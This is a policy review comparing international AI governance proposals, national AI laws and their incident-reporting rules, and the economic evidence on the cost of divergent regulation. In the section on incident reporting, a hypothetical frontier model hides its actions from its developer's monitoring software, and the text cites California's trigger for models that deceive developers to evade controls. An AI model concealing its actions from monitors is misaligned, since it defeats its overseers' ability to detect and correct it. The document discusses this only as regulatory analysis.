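Aviation, finance and the ozone treaty show that governments will sometimes change their own laws to keep access to foreign markets, but three cases are too few to establish how often this works. Trager and colleagues built their proposal on regimes they regard as successful, and a fair test would also count the agreements that used similar methods and failed. *International AI Institutions* found 35 organisations that writers on AI commonly use as examples and added 24 promising ones that those writers rarely discuss, so other precedents were available.

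A broader comparison of treaties gives some support to enforcement. Steven Hoffman and colleagues, whose 2022 study Trager and colleagues cite, reviewed research on many treaties and found that most had failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. In other areas, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to help. This is better evidence than a few selected successes, but it does not show that trade bans would work for AI, because a treaty that bans products requires its members to give something up, while one that lowers tariffs gives them something they want.

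Another difficulty is that the historical models are old. Fifty-two governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944, at the invitation of the United States. *International AI Institutions* warns that people who propose institutions modelled on such organisations often underestimate how much has changed. States now tend to adapt existing bodies, and American policy has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

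### Controlling chips instead of software

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (dated September 2024, online July 2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would check national rules on frontier AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks civilian nuclear programmes. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would avoid part of the customs problem by barring countries without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips.

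Belfield would introduce the chip controls gradually. Each advanced chip would first get a unique number in a registry. Auditors would then track chips from owner to owner and make random checks, and manufacturers might later build security features into the chips. The agreement would help enforce the agency's standards only after these steps.

Controls on chips are easier to police than a ban on software, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. Belfield reports that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The largest training runs also need enormous data centres. By 2030 one might use five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people.

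The plan assumes that progress will keep depending on ever more computing power. Belfield accepts that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so chip controls would do little about a model that someone had already copied or stolen. The standards would also need frequent revision. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ calculations as an example of a threshold for licensing a training run, and about a year later Belfield described 10²⁶ as the emerging norm.

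The nuclear precedent is also a weaker model for AI governance than it looks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this worked largely because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit the spread of weapons, and other countries had no alternative supplier. The United States and China have no such agreement on AI, and a country that dislikes American conditions may be able to buy from China.

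Control of hardware also matters to other recent proposals. Bostrom's 2025 shareholding model includes the key-based veto over data centres. A chip registry could help states check that others were keeping to a moratorium like the one Roussel and colleagues discussed in 2026.

### A network of overlapping bodies

Like Sabbah and Uziel in 2026, the Carnegie Endowment doubts that any one organisation could govern AI. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy works this way, with a UN framework convention, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks and coalitions of cities.

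International AI governance requires several tasks at once, and the same countries need not take part in all of them. The Carnegie Endowment names four: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits, and preventing threats to international security. China and the United States might sit on the same scientific panel, for example, while the G7 agrees on stricter standards among its own members. Work can also begin without a treaty, which would be slow to negotiate and might never pass the US Senate.

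The UN's climate panel is a precedent for international reports on AI, but it would need adapting. It publishes its main assessments every six or seven years, and a report on AI would be badly out of date by then. The Carnegie Endowment proposes speeding this up with smaller panels on particular questions, as the ozone treaty has, and issuing early warnings between reports.

One proposal for dealing with differing national rules would require governments to report their AI laws to an international clearinghouse, as WTO members report their subsidies. Developers could then look up what each country requires, and officials could see where their rules conflict before the rules take effect. No government would have to change its laws, which makes the proposal easy to accept but limits what it can achieve.

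Because no one is in charge of a network of institutions, two bodies can duplicate each other's work or each leave a problem to the other, and a government that dislikes a decision can take the matter to a friendlier forum. The Carnegie Endowment treats cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers has left governance there extremely fragmented. Carnegie mainly recommends that countries agree on shared principles early. This may not help much, since Carnegie also finds that governments already endorse similar principles and still regulate differently.

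### One organisation or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare a single AI organisation with several. By "fragmentation" they mean that many international bodies deal with one subject. This differs from regulatory fragmentation, since a single world body could still leave every country with its own AI law. They weigh six considerations:

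| Consideration | Historical case | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules | One body |
| Efficiency and participation | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain the staff and budgets of poorer states | One body |
| Speed and flexibility | A 1947 tariff round among 19 countries took 8 months; one among 125 took 91 months | Several bodies |
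| Wide membership or strict rules | The Paris climate agreement has few legal duties, partly so that the United States could join | Several bodies |
| Forum shopping | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to the WTO; campaigners against landmines created a new forum and got a ban | Depends on who moves and why |
| Coordination | GATT and many smaller trade agreements came together in the WTO, but only after decades | Either |

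The WTO case shows how powerful a central body can become, but also that fear of trade law has discouraged other treaties from using the kind of restrictions that Trager and colleagues' scheme needs.

A single organisation would give lobbyists one target. But Cihon and colleagues note that powerful interests could also capture a network of organisations, because smaller parties cannot afford to send people to every meeting.

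Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body with a manageable set of related issues could be better than the present mixture. But a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would be hard to reform and would stand in the way of something better. The cases illustrate each consideration but don't measure it, so adding up the table can't settle the question. Cihon and colleagues also point out that the trade and financial institutions had American support from the beginning. The strength of those institutions may have come more from that support than from having one central body.

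A central body would be of little use if the leading AI states refused to join, even for cross-border risks, where the case for common rules is strongest.

Cihon and colleagues expected many bodies to persist and recommended monitoring how they develop. Researchers could survey officials and use software to compare documents, to find out whether the bodies contradict one another or cooperate, and whether anyone is filling the gaps. Ozone and climate treaties have contradicted each other in the past. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol aimed to reduce emissions of the same gases. Monitoring could have revealed the conflict at once, but governments would still have had to negotiate the amendment they finally agreed in 2016.

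## Comparisons of legal texts: where national AI rules agree and differ

Cihon, Maas and Kemp suggested using software to compare the documents of international bodies. Other researchers have made similar comparisons of national AI laws, mostly by hand. Their studies give the most direct evidence of how much the rules differ as written.

### How researchers turn laws into data

To compare national AI rules, researchers choose a set of texts and split each one into provisions. They code each provision for features such as its subject, whether it is legally binding, the duty it creates and who has to perform that duty. They can then count how often each code appears in each jurisdiction.

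Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, shows how coding choices can affect a comparison. Article 12, as translated in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. A coder could record this as one provision about incidents, or as two duties (repair and notification) for each of two kinds of company, which makes four entries. Vietnam would look four times as active in the second dataset, though neither method would be wrong.

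The tracker run by Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based monitoring project, often lists parts of the same legal text separately. Decree 142, which implements the Vietnamese law, has separate entries for business registration, data protection and the criteria for classifying risky systems. This is useful to a company looking for one type of rule, but the number of entries is a poor measure of how many laws a country has passed.

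The choice of texts to compare matters as much as the codes used to classify them. A tracker described in the newsletter techieray includes general laws that also apply to AI. Privacy, data protection and cybersecurity dominate it, with 1,825 entries across 133 jurisdictions, while copyright has about 240. In a study limited to laws written specifically for AI, data protection is a much smaller subject, because most countries had already dealt with it in other laws.

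*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions chosen for their different approaches, and cautions that such a sample "cannot establish global prevalence". Finding a rule in six of the eight, for example, would not show that three-quarters of the world's governments had it. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) argues for a stable set of categories, so that researchers can follow changes over time even when governments replace their laws.

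### Seven jurisdictions in 2024

Johannes Fritz and Tommaso Giardini, who oversee Digital Policy Alert, published an early comparison in May 2024. They went through 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions paragraph by paragraph and linked each requirement to one of the OECD AI Principles, which 47 governments had endorsed. This let them test whether governments that agreed on aims had also written similar rules.

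Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, counted 74 requirements in the AI rulebooks of seven jurisdictions, which applied them 744 times in total. (Their later article for ProMarket gives 70 requirements.) Only three appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in just one or two.

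Fritz and Giardini describe three levels of difference. Governments give the principles different priority, they choose different duties to carry out the same principle, and they write the same duty in different detail. China and the EU differ at every level when it comes to fairness:

| Level | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Over 30% of requirements concern fairness | 15% concern fairness; over 40% concern accountability |
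| Choice of duty | Non-discrimination, data protection and content moderation | Non-discrimination, data protection and human oversight |
| Detail of the non-discrimination duty | Generative AI must not produce ethnically discriminatory content; recommendation algorithms must not discriminate on price | A ban on social scoring; high-risk systems must guard against biased training data and monitor for discrimination |

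Differences in detail probably matter most to a developer. A company could satisfy China's rule on ethnic content by filtering its chatbot's output, but this would not help it meet the EU's rule on the data used to train a hiring tool. A table of shared requirements would still list both rules under "non-discrimination".

The percentages are harder to interpret. If one law has 200 requirements, 30 of them on fairness, and another has 60, with 20 on fairness, the first has more fairness requirements but a smaller share of them (15% against 33%). A low share can therefore mean either that a government cares less about fairness or that its law has many requirements on other subjects.

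The study also came early, when South Korea and Brazil had only bills. Brazil's had still not passed by the end of July 2026. Fritz and Giardini want governments to make their rules interoperable while most of those rules are still new. They consider a single world rulebook neither realistic nor desirable.

### Rules about who may enter a market

The OECD AI Principles focus on qualities that AI should have: inclusivity, fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. They leave each government to decide whether a company needs permission before selling an AI system.

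In VGP's translation of Vietnam's AI law, a high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment before anyone puts it into service. The provider must also notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of the system's risk level before then.

Licensing and local-office requirements limit what a crosswalk can do. If one country has such a requirement and another does not, the second country's column in the table is blank. A developer could follow all the OECD principles and still not be allowed to sell in the first country.

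The February 2026 draft of Vietnam's Decree 142 contained a local operations requirement, but Digital Policy Alert records it as rejected when the prime minister signed the final version on 30 April. The law itself still requires some foreign companies to have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, this applies to providers of certain high-risk systems that need mandatory certification, and the decree does not make clear how far it applies to services sold from abroad.

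### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

The most detailed recent comparison, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), covers places that have to govern models built elsewhere, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

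Five researchers divided the jurisdictions among themselves and searched official sources for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used versions of the AI model Claude Opus to find candidate passages and suggest codes for most of the records, and a researcher checked each suggestion against the original text. Local experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The team also recorded when a completed search found nothing on a subject, so readers can tell a country without a rule from one that nobody examined.

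Each jurisdiction was coded by a single researcher, so some apparent differences between countries could be differences between coders, although a shared codebook and the expert reviews should have reduced this. The categories also come partly from the EU AI Act, which Schwab and colleagues acknowledge partly explains the EU's strong showing.

The comparison covers 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions address all four subjects, counting France and Germany, which get some of their coverage from EU law. But only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

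The gap is widest for testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six are binding and most let companies or agencies check their own systems. Governments usually name a type of test without saying what result counts as passing. Two countries may therefore both require "safety testing" but accept very different evidence of it.

Similar concerns also lead to different bans and safeguards. On the risk that people lose control of an AI system, the United Arab Emirates' ethics principles rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. New South Wales in Australia asks about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, developers commit not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable. A kill switch that helps a developer meet the Australian requirement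 would do little to meet the Indian one.

Some of the study's conclusions depend on fine distinctions. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Act as a binding duty on the company that built the model. Anyone using the study to decide whether the Korean and European rules match would have to read Article 30 itself.

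### Different legal routes

Governments also put their rules in different kinds of law. South Korea has a general AI statute with a decree under it. France and Germany rely on the EU for their binding rules and add guidance. Britain and Australia spread AI governance across many documents, with binding provisions only in sector-specific laws. Kenya has a national strategy and a bill, while Chile and Nigeria have only bills.

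A general AI law and a sectoral rule can apply to different companies even when their wording is the same. A financial regulator can quickly tell banks how to manage AI because it already supervises them, but it usually has no authority over the company that trained the model. Sectoral duties also tend to apply only in the situations that the older law covered. For example, if a bank has to report data breaches, it may not have to report a dangerous AI failure that exposes no personal data.

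This makes mutual recognition harder. A British financial supervisor and a Korean AI ministry may want the same information, but they oversee different firms, and each may be unable to accept a certificate on behalf of the other regulators in its country.

### Definitions and computing thresholds

A company first has to work out whether a law applies to its model. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions and found that 17 define general-purpose AI or a related term, such as "generative AI". Yet 15 of the 20 binding instruments in the study contain no such definition. Governments have defined these models mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where a vague definition does the least harm because the documents are not binding.

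More than two-thirds of the 52 definitions leave out the ability to do many kinds of task, which is what makes a model general-purpose. Many instead describe what a system produces, such as text or images. Singapore's framework for generative AI covers a small image generator but not a highly capable model that generates no content.

The EU and South Korea are the only jurisdictions in the study that also use a computing threshold, based on the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used to train a model. California, which is outside the study, does the same in SB 53.

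| Law | Threshold | Effect of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes "systemic risk", but the developer can argue that the model is an exception |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | 10²⁶ operations | The model falls in the regulated class only if it is also state of the art and meets a test of severe impact |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The model is a "frontier model" |

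The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, but the model would fall below the thresholds in the other two jurisdictions. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed all three thresholds, though South Korea would still have to apply its other two tests. These differences don't put the laws in conflict, because a developer can meet the EU's duties and have no extra duties elsewhere.

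Schwab and colleagues point out that numbers are easier to align than descriptions. But even if the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, its law and South Korea's would still cover different models, because exceeding the EU's threshold creates a presumption that the company has to rebut, while exceeding South Korea's meets only one of three conditions.

### One duty in four laws: reporting a serious incident

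Nearly everyone agrees that incident reporting should alert authorities to dangerous failures quickly enough to limit the damage and warn others, but national rules differ on whether to require it. Vietnam's law requires incident reporting, while South Korea's AI Act creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only South Korean provision for such reporting in Schwab and colleagues' study is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

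The EU has two main rules, one for high-risk systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, follows California's SB 53 closely.

| Law and who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority of the member state where the incident happened | A first report may be incomplete, with a full one to follow |
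| EU AI Act, Article 55: providers of models with systemic risk | Same definition of a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
| California SB 53: frontier developers | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Date; why the incident qualifies; a short plain description; whether it involved internal use |
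| New York RAISE Act: large frontier developers | Largely as in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely as in California |
| Vietnam's AI law and Decree 142: providers and deployers | An event that causes, or risks causing, significant harm to life, health, rights, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment, or that disrupts key information systems | 72 hours if urgent; otherwise five working days | National AI portal | Preliminary report; follow-up within 15 days |

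California also requires a report within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and the main rules for that category do not start until December 2027. Since the 2026 amendment, some providers covered by Article 73 report directly to the AI Office, with the same deadlines. In Vietnam, the Ministry of Science and Technology runs the portal, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*.

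Vietnam's deadlines also show how a coder's reading can change the result. The table follows Tilleke & Gibbins, which separates urgent incidents from other serious ones. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) applies the 72-hour deadline to serious incidents. On that reading, a company would have to report a serious but less urgent incident sooner than the table indicates.

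### Could one report satisfy all four?

The reporting triggers determine whether a company must file four reports, one or none. Three hypothetical incidents show how much the triggers differ, assuming that each law's rules are in force and cover the company and the system.

In the first case, a hospital's triage tool gives bad advice and a patient dies. The EU and Vietnam both require a report, the EU within 10 days. California and New York probably do not, even if the tool runs on a frontier model, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is far below their threshold for a catastrophe. California sets that threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

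In the second case, a frontier model hides its actions from the developer's monitoring software, and the developer stops it before anyone is hurt. California requires a report if the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Vietnam may require one too, because its definition includes events that only risk causing harm. The EU would not normally count the event as a serious incident, because its definition requires actual harm.

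In the third, criminals steal a frontier model and use it to cause a long power cut in which people are injured. This could meet every trigger. The developer could prepare one file with the dates, the model, the cause, the harm, the reasons for reporting and the planned response. If it finished a first version within a day, it would probably meet all the deadlines, and it could send corrections later.

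In a case like the third, a developer could therefore use one document for all four jurisdictions, but would have to submit it separately to each authority because none of the four laws lets a report to a foreign government count as a report at home. SB 53 comes closest to this kind of recognition. It lets California designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply by following that rule. The provision does not cover the laws of other countries or of New York.

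Duplication also occurs inside a single country. Tilleke & Gibbins explains that a company reporting an AI incident in Vietnam must also meet any separate reporting duties under cybersecurity, data protection or sectoral law. Fritz and Giardini worry that such overlaps keep companies busy with notifications when they should be containing the damage. A shared form would help. The OECD proposed one with 29 criteria in 2025, though a company might reasonably hesitate to tell every government how thieves got past its security.

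A shared form would not settle which events to report. In a 2026 comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act, discussed by Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and colleagues found that the two laws use different harm categories. Governments would have to agree on those categories before a common reporting trigger could work, and they may have good reasons not to. California wrote its law for catastrophes, and reports of every medical error would overwhelm its emergency office with cases that health regulators handle better.

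Another gap would remain even if all the laws matched. Every duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires an organisation to report on its own system or conduct. If five models in five countries each caused a few small failures of the same kind, the companies might each have nothing serious enough to report, and no authority would be responsible for connecting the failures.

Schwab and colleagues also conclude that, outside the EU, no provider has a binding duty in force to report serious AI incidents, and that no instrument requires near misses to be reported. Both conclusions cover only their twenty jurisdictions, which do not include Vietnam. Vietnam's law appears to require reporting of both serious incidents and near misses.

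### What the wording leaves out

The text of a country's AI rules may not show how strict they are in practice. Japan has no binding provisions in Schwab and colleagues' dataset, but an expert they interviewed said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the United Arab Emirates risks its licence if it ignores the central bank's AI guidance, even though the guidance is formally non-binding. South Korea's AI Act is binding, but regulators are generally holding off on fines during 2026. A comparison of texts would rank South Korea as stricter than Japan, but a company operating in both might disagree.

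Countries can also enforce identical texts differently, as Ireland's record on the GDPR shows. Schwab and colleagues did not observe whether companies file the reports the laws require or whether authorities act on those reports, and they recommend fieldwork to find out.

Differences in wording also don't show how much it costs developers to comply with differing rules. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on this. One is that differing rules are fairly cheap to follow, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and because making a separate version for each market would be expensive, developers that sign the code are likely to apply its measures worldwide.

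Both could be right about different rules. A count of requirements gives each one equal weight, but filing four incident reports takes some staff time, while a rule that forces a developer to retrain a model could cost millions.

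## Statistical and survey evidence on the cost of differing rules

A company that sells an AI system in two countries pays to comply with the rules and may pay extra because they differ. Suppose complying with the EU's rules alone would cost €100,000 and complying with South Korea's alone would cost €80,000, but €60,000 of the Korean work would repeat work done for the EU. If South Korea accepts the European work, the company pays €120,000 in total; otherwise it pays €180,000. Of that €180,000, €100,000 is the cost of having a rule at all, €20,000 comes from the difference between the rules, and €60,000 comes from South Korea not recognizing the European work.

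Many figures that people quote against fragmentation cover only the €100,000. Economists have tried to estimate the rest in other fields, mainly trade in services and data rules, but those results may not apply to AI.

### Cost estimates for the EU AI Act

The best-known figures come from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners wrote for the European Commission. It estimated that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation used the study to estimate the cost to the whole economy in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor calls "pro-industry".

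CEPS disputed Mueller's €31 billion estimate in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all investment in AI, but the Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed were about 10% of the total. Correcting this alone would reduce the estimate to about €3.1 billion. The true figure would be lower still, because 17% is the cost for a company that doesn't already do any of the required work.

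Mueller also claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Most of this is the cost of a quality management system, which is the documented procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. CEPS had estimated that such a system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and it thinks Mueller probably added the €330,000 and the €71,400 together. A company that already has a system would not pay the set-up cost again.

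ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) gives both sides of the dispute over whether to count the cost of a quality management system. Mueller defended counting it. Commission staff replied that this would be misleading because most companies making AI already had such a system. The Commission estimated a maximum of around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. Much of the gap between €10,000 and €400,000 therefore depends on how many AI companies lack a quality management system, which neither side had measured.

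Recent publications still use the disputed numbers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the 17% and the €400,000. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an article by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, repeats the €31 billion in its headline but never explains it. The article puts the initial cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000, but the higher figure includes €300,000 of annual operating costs. DIGITALEUROPE also estimates that the Act costs businesses €3.3 billion a year. The Commission's 2021 estimate was €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

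The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) states that there are "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act costs businesses, because most of it did not yet apply. The high-risk rules still do not apply, so every figure for their cost is a forecast.

None of these estimates measures the cost of differing national rules, because a company that sold only in France would pay the same costs. A company that sells across Europe might even pay less under the Act than under 27 separate national laws, but the estimates don't include that comparison.

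The European Commission came closest to estimating the cost of duplicated supervision when it proposed giving its AI Office more of the work that national authorities would otherwise do. It assumed that 55 officials in Brussels could replace 117 in the member states, saving governments about €3.7 million a year. It also expected companies to save money, since each would deal with one regulator instead of 27, but it did not estimate how much.

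### Surveys of companies about AI rules

In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had signed its AI Pact, a voluntary promise to follow parts of the Act early. It received 44 responses, about half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. About 57% of respondents expected difficulties from fragmented governance, in which different authorities supervise different parts of the law. This suggests that companies worry about inconsistent enforcement even under a single law, but the Commission did not ask what the inconsistency would cost.

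The Commission also asked how much more compliance would cost without technical standards. It calculated an average increase of 34% from the answers and used this to estimate that delaying the high-risk rules would save companies €68 million to €204 million a year.

| Expected increase in cost | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Over 80% | 20% |
| 50–80% | 13% |
| 20–50% | 27% |
| No estimate given | 40% |

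The average is 34% only if companies that gave no estimate count as expecting no increase. Without them, it would be about 57%. Both figures rely on a few dozen volunteers predicting their own costs, and companies that wanted a delay had a reason to predict high ones.

A separate Commission panel asked small and medium-sized companies what they found difficult about the Act. Thirty per cent said they were unsure which rules applied to them, while 8% mentioned bureaucratic hurdles or duplication with existing procedures.

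Firms that sell compliance advice also run surveys, and they benefit if clients think the rules are hard to follow. The consultancy BRG surveyed 214 corporate leaders and lawyers in several regions for its *Global AI Regulation Report*. Only about a third thought current AI regulation was very effective, but that is little evidence of what the rules cost. In a KPMG survey that CIO Dive reported, more than half of executives expected data privacy and security requirements to raise their costs, but this is the cost of having rules at all, not the added cost of rules that differ between countries.

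The law firm Womble Bond Dickinson asked its clients about AI in 2026. The Global Legal Post's *Companies deploying AI without 'understanding' risks and legal impacts* reports that most had not changed their AI plans even though the rules were becoming more complex. This is some evidence against the claim that differing rules stop companies from using AI, though those that continue may still be paying more.

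### Borrowed evidence: trade in services

Economists usually estimate the effect of differing rules with a gravity model, so called because it resembles Newton's law. Two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. Adding a measure of how much their rules differ, *H*, gives a simplified equation:

exports = *k* × (size of exporter × size of importer ÷ distance^*b*) × e^(−*aH*)

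Here *k* is a constant. The researcher uses data on many pairs of countries to find the values of *a* and *b* that fit best. If *a* is above zero, countries with more similar rules trade more than their size and distance would predict.

Hildegunn Nordås built such a measure for 42 countries in the OECD's *STRI* (2016), named after the organisation's Services Trade Restrictiveness Index. Nordås compared each pair of countries rule by rule, scoring 0 if they matched and 1 if they differed. For example, Iceland and Norway both required most of a company's directors to be residents, so they score 0 on this rule. Austria did not, so Norway and Austria score 1. The weighted average of a pair's scores is *H*, which runs from 0 if all their rules match to 1 if none do.

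The estimate uses services exports from 2011 to 2013. It controls for shared borders, languages, legal traditions, colonial history and EU membership, and for anything else particular to one exporter or importer in a given year. The estimated value of *a* is 0.586. Lowering *H* by 0.05 therefore raises exports by about 3% (e^(0.586 × 0.05) ≈ 1.03), though Nordås reports 2.5%.

This average combines very different results for open and closed markets. Among countries with few restrictions on foreign services, a 0.05 reduction in *H* goes with about 13% more exports. Among fairly restrictive countries the figure is 3%, and among the most restrictive, greater similarity goes with less trade. Two countries that both shut out foreign companies have similar rules, but the similarity doesn't help them trade. Governments that harmonise on very restrictive rules could therefore reduce trade.

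Computer services are the sector closest to AI. Nordås's estimate for them implies about 8% more exports for a 0.05 reduction in the index, with a 95% range from under 1% to about 17%. The effect in this sector is not statistically significant with a second version of the index.

These results are also weak evidence about AI rules because about 60% of the measured difference between countries comes from restrictions on foreign companies entering the market and on people moving to work there. Few of these restrictions resemble a requirement to run a safety test or report an incident. Countries with similar rules may also trade more for reasons the model doesn't control for. And as *Addressing Regulatory Barriers to Trade in Services* points out, evidence of this kind comes mostly from OECD countries, so it may not hold for poorer ones.

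Some studies come closer to estimating the value of recognition. In *Quantifying Regulatory Barriers to Services Trade*, Nordås and Kox estimate that services trade through local branches and subsidiaries could grow by 13% to 30% if all the countries in their sample harmonised their rules or recognised each other's. Henk Kox and Arjan Lejour had earlier forecast that a draft EU law on services would raise trade within the EU by 30% to 62%. The draft would have let a company use its home country's licences throughout the EU, with few exceptions. Legislators dropped this principle, and a later study cut the forecast by about a third. If both forecasts are right, recognition would have produced about a third of the gain.

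### Borrowed evidence: rules on data

Data rules are more relevant to AI because developers often collect data in one country and process it in another. The OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) models what would happen if governments changed their rules on sending data abroad.

| Scenario | Change in world exports | Change in world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| No country regulates data transfers | −2.12% | −0.91% |
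| All countries allow transfers with safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Rival blocs restrict transfers to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| Every country restricts transfers to all others | −8.45% | −4.53% |

The third scenario, on fragmentation, sorts countries by their UN votes into a Western bloc, an Eastern bloc and a non-aligned group. Countries in the Western and Eastern blocs let data go to the other bloc only with case-by-case permission. The executive summary gives the loss as more than 1% of GDP, slightly above the model's own result.

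This scenario estimates the cost of near-prohibitions between rivals, not the cost of two moderate laws that require different paperwork. Even in the scenario with the largest gain, countries use more than one type of safeguard, so the gain does not require identical rules.

The scenario results are also calculated from what the modellers put in, because nobody has seen the world economy divide in this way. They used a gravity model to estimate how data rules affect trade costs. To estimate the benefits of these rules, they assumed that people buy more from companies that have to protect customers' data, and based the size of this effect partly on a questionnaire.

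In the OECD/WTO model, abolishing all rules on data transfers raises world GDP by 1.28% if only trade costs are counted, but lowers it by 0.91% if lost trust is counted too. The conclusion that some regulation is better than none therefore depends on a 2022 survey of 85 companies, of which three-quarters were large and 25 were Japanese. The survey asked whether safeguards "can have a positive impact on trust and therefore sales", wording that encourages agreement. About 55% agreed, and a third of respondents did not know what the costs or benefits would be. The OECD/WTO paper acknowledges that the sample is not representative and describes its scenarios as hypothetical.

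The cost answers have a similar weakness. Companies expected their data management costs to rise by an average of 55% if they had to store data locally and could not send it abroad. But 8% said they would have to stop operating in some markets, and the average includes each of those answers as a 500% increase. Those few companies could account for about 40 of the 55 percentage points.

The report also cites an observed result about AI itself, from a 2023 study by Sun and Trefler. The study found that adopting AI raised a product's number of foreign users about tenfold, but the increase was only half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows. This suggests that data restrictions limit trade in AI products. But the study measures how strict a country's rules are, not how far they differ from those in the developer's home country.

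According to Global Trade Review's *AI could boost trade by nearly 40%*, the WTO projected in 2025 that AI could raise world trade by 34% to 37% by 2040, depending on how far poorer countries catch up in policy and technology. These figures are gains from AI, and the difference between them is not an estimate of the cost of fragmented rules. The IMF's estimate that a fragmented world economy could lose 7% of GDP doesn't isolate the cost of differing AI rules either, because it includes general increases in tariffs and other trade barriers.

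### Do small companies bear more of the cost?

Fixed costs probably burden small companies more. CEPS estimated that maintaining a quality management system costs €71,400 a year, which is 3.6% of revenue for a company with sales of €2 million and 0.07% for one with sales of €100 million. Governments can reduce this gap by requiring less of small companies. The AI Act already lets the smallest companies use a simplified system, and in 2025 the Commission proposed extending this to all small and medium-sized companies.

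Other costs grow with company size. The Commission expected the Act's duty to train staff in AI to cost large companies more, because they have more people to train. In the OECD/WTO questionnaire, about half the cost of complying with rules on data transfers was fixed, and the rest rose with the number of sales or transfers.

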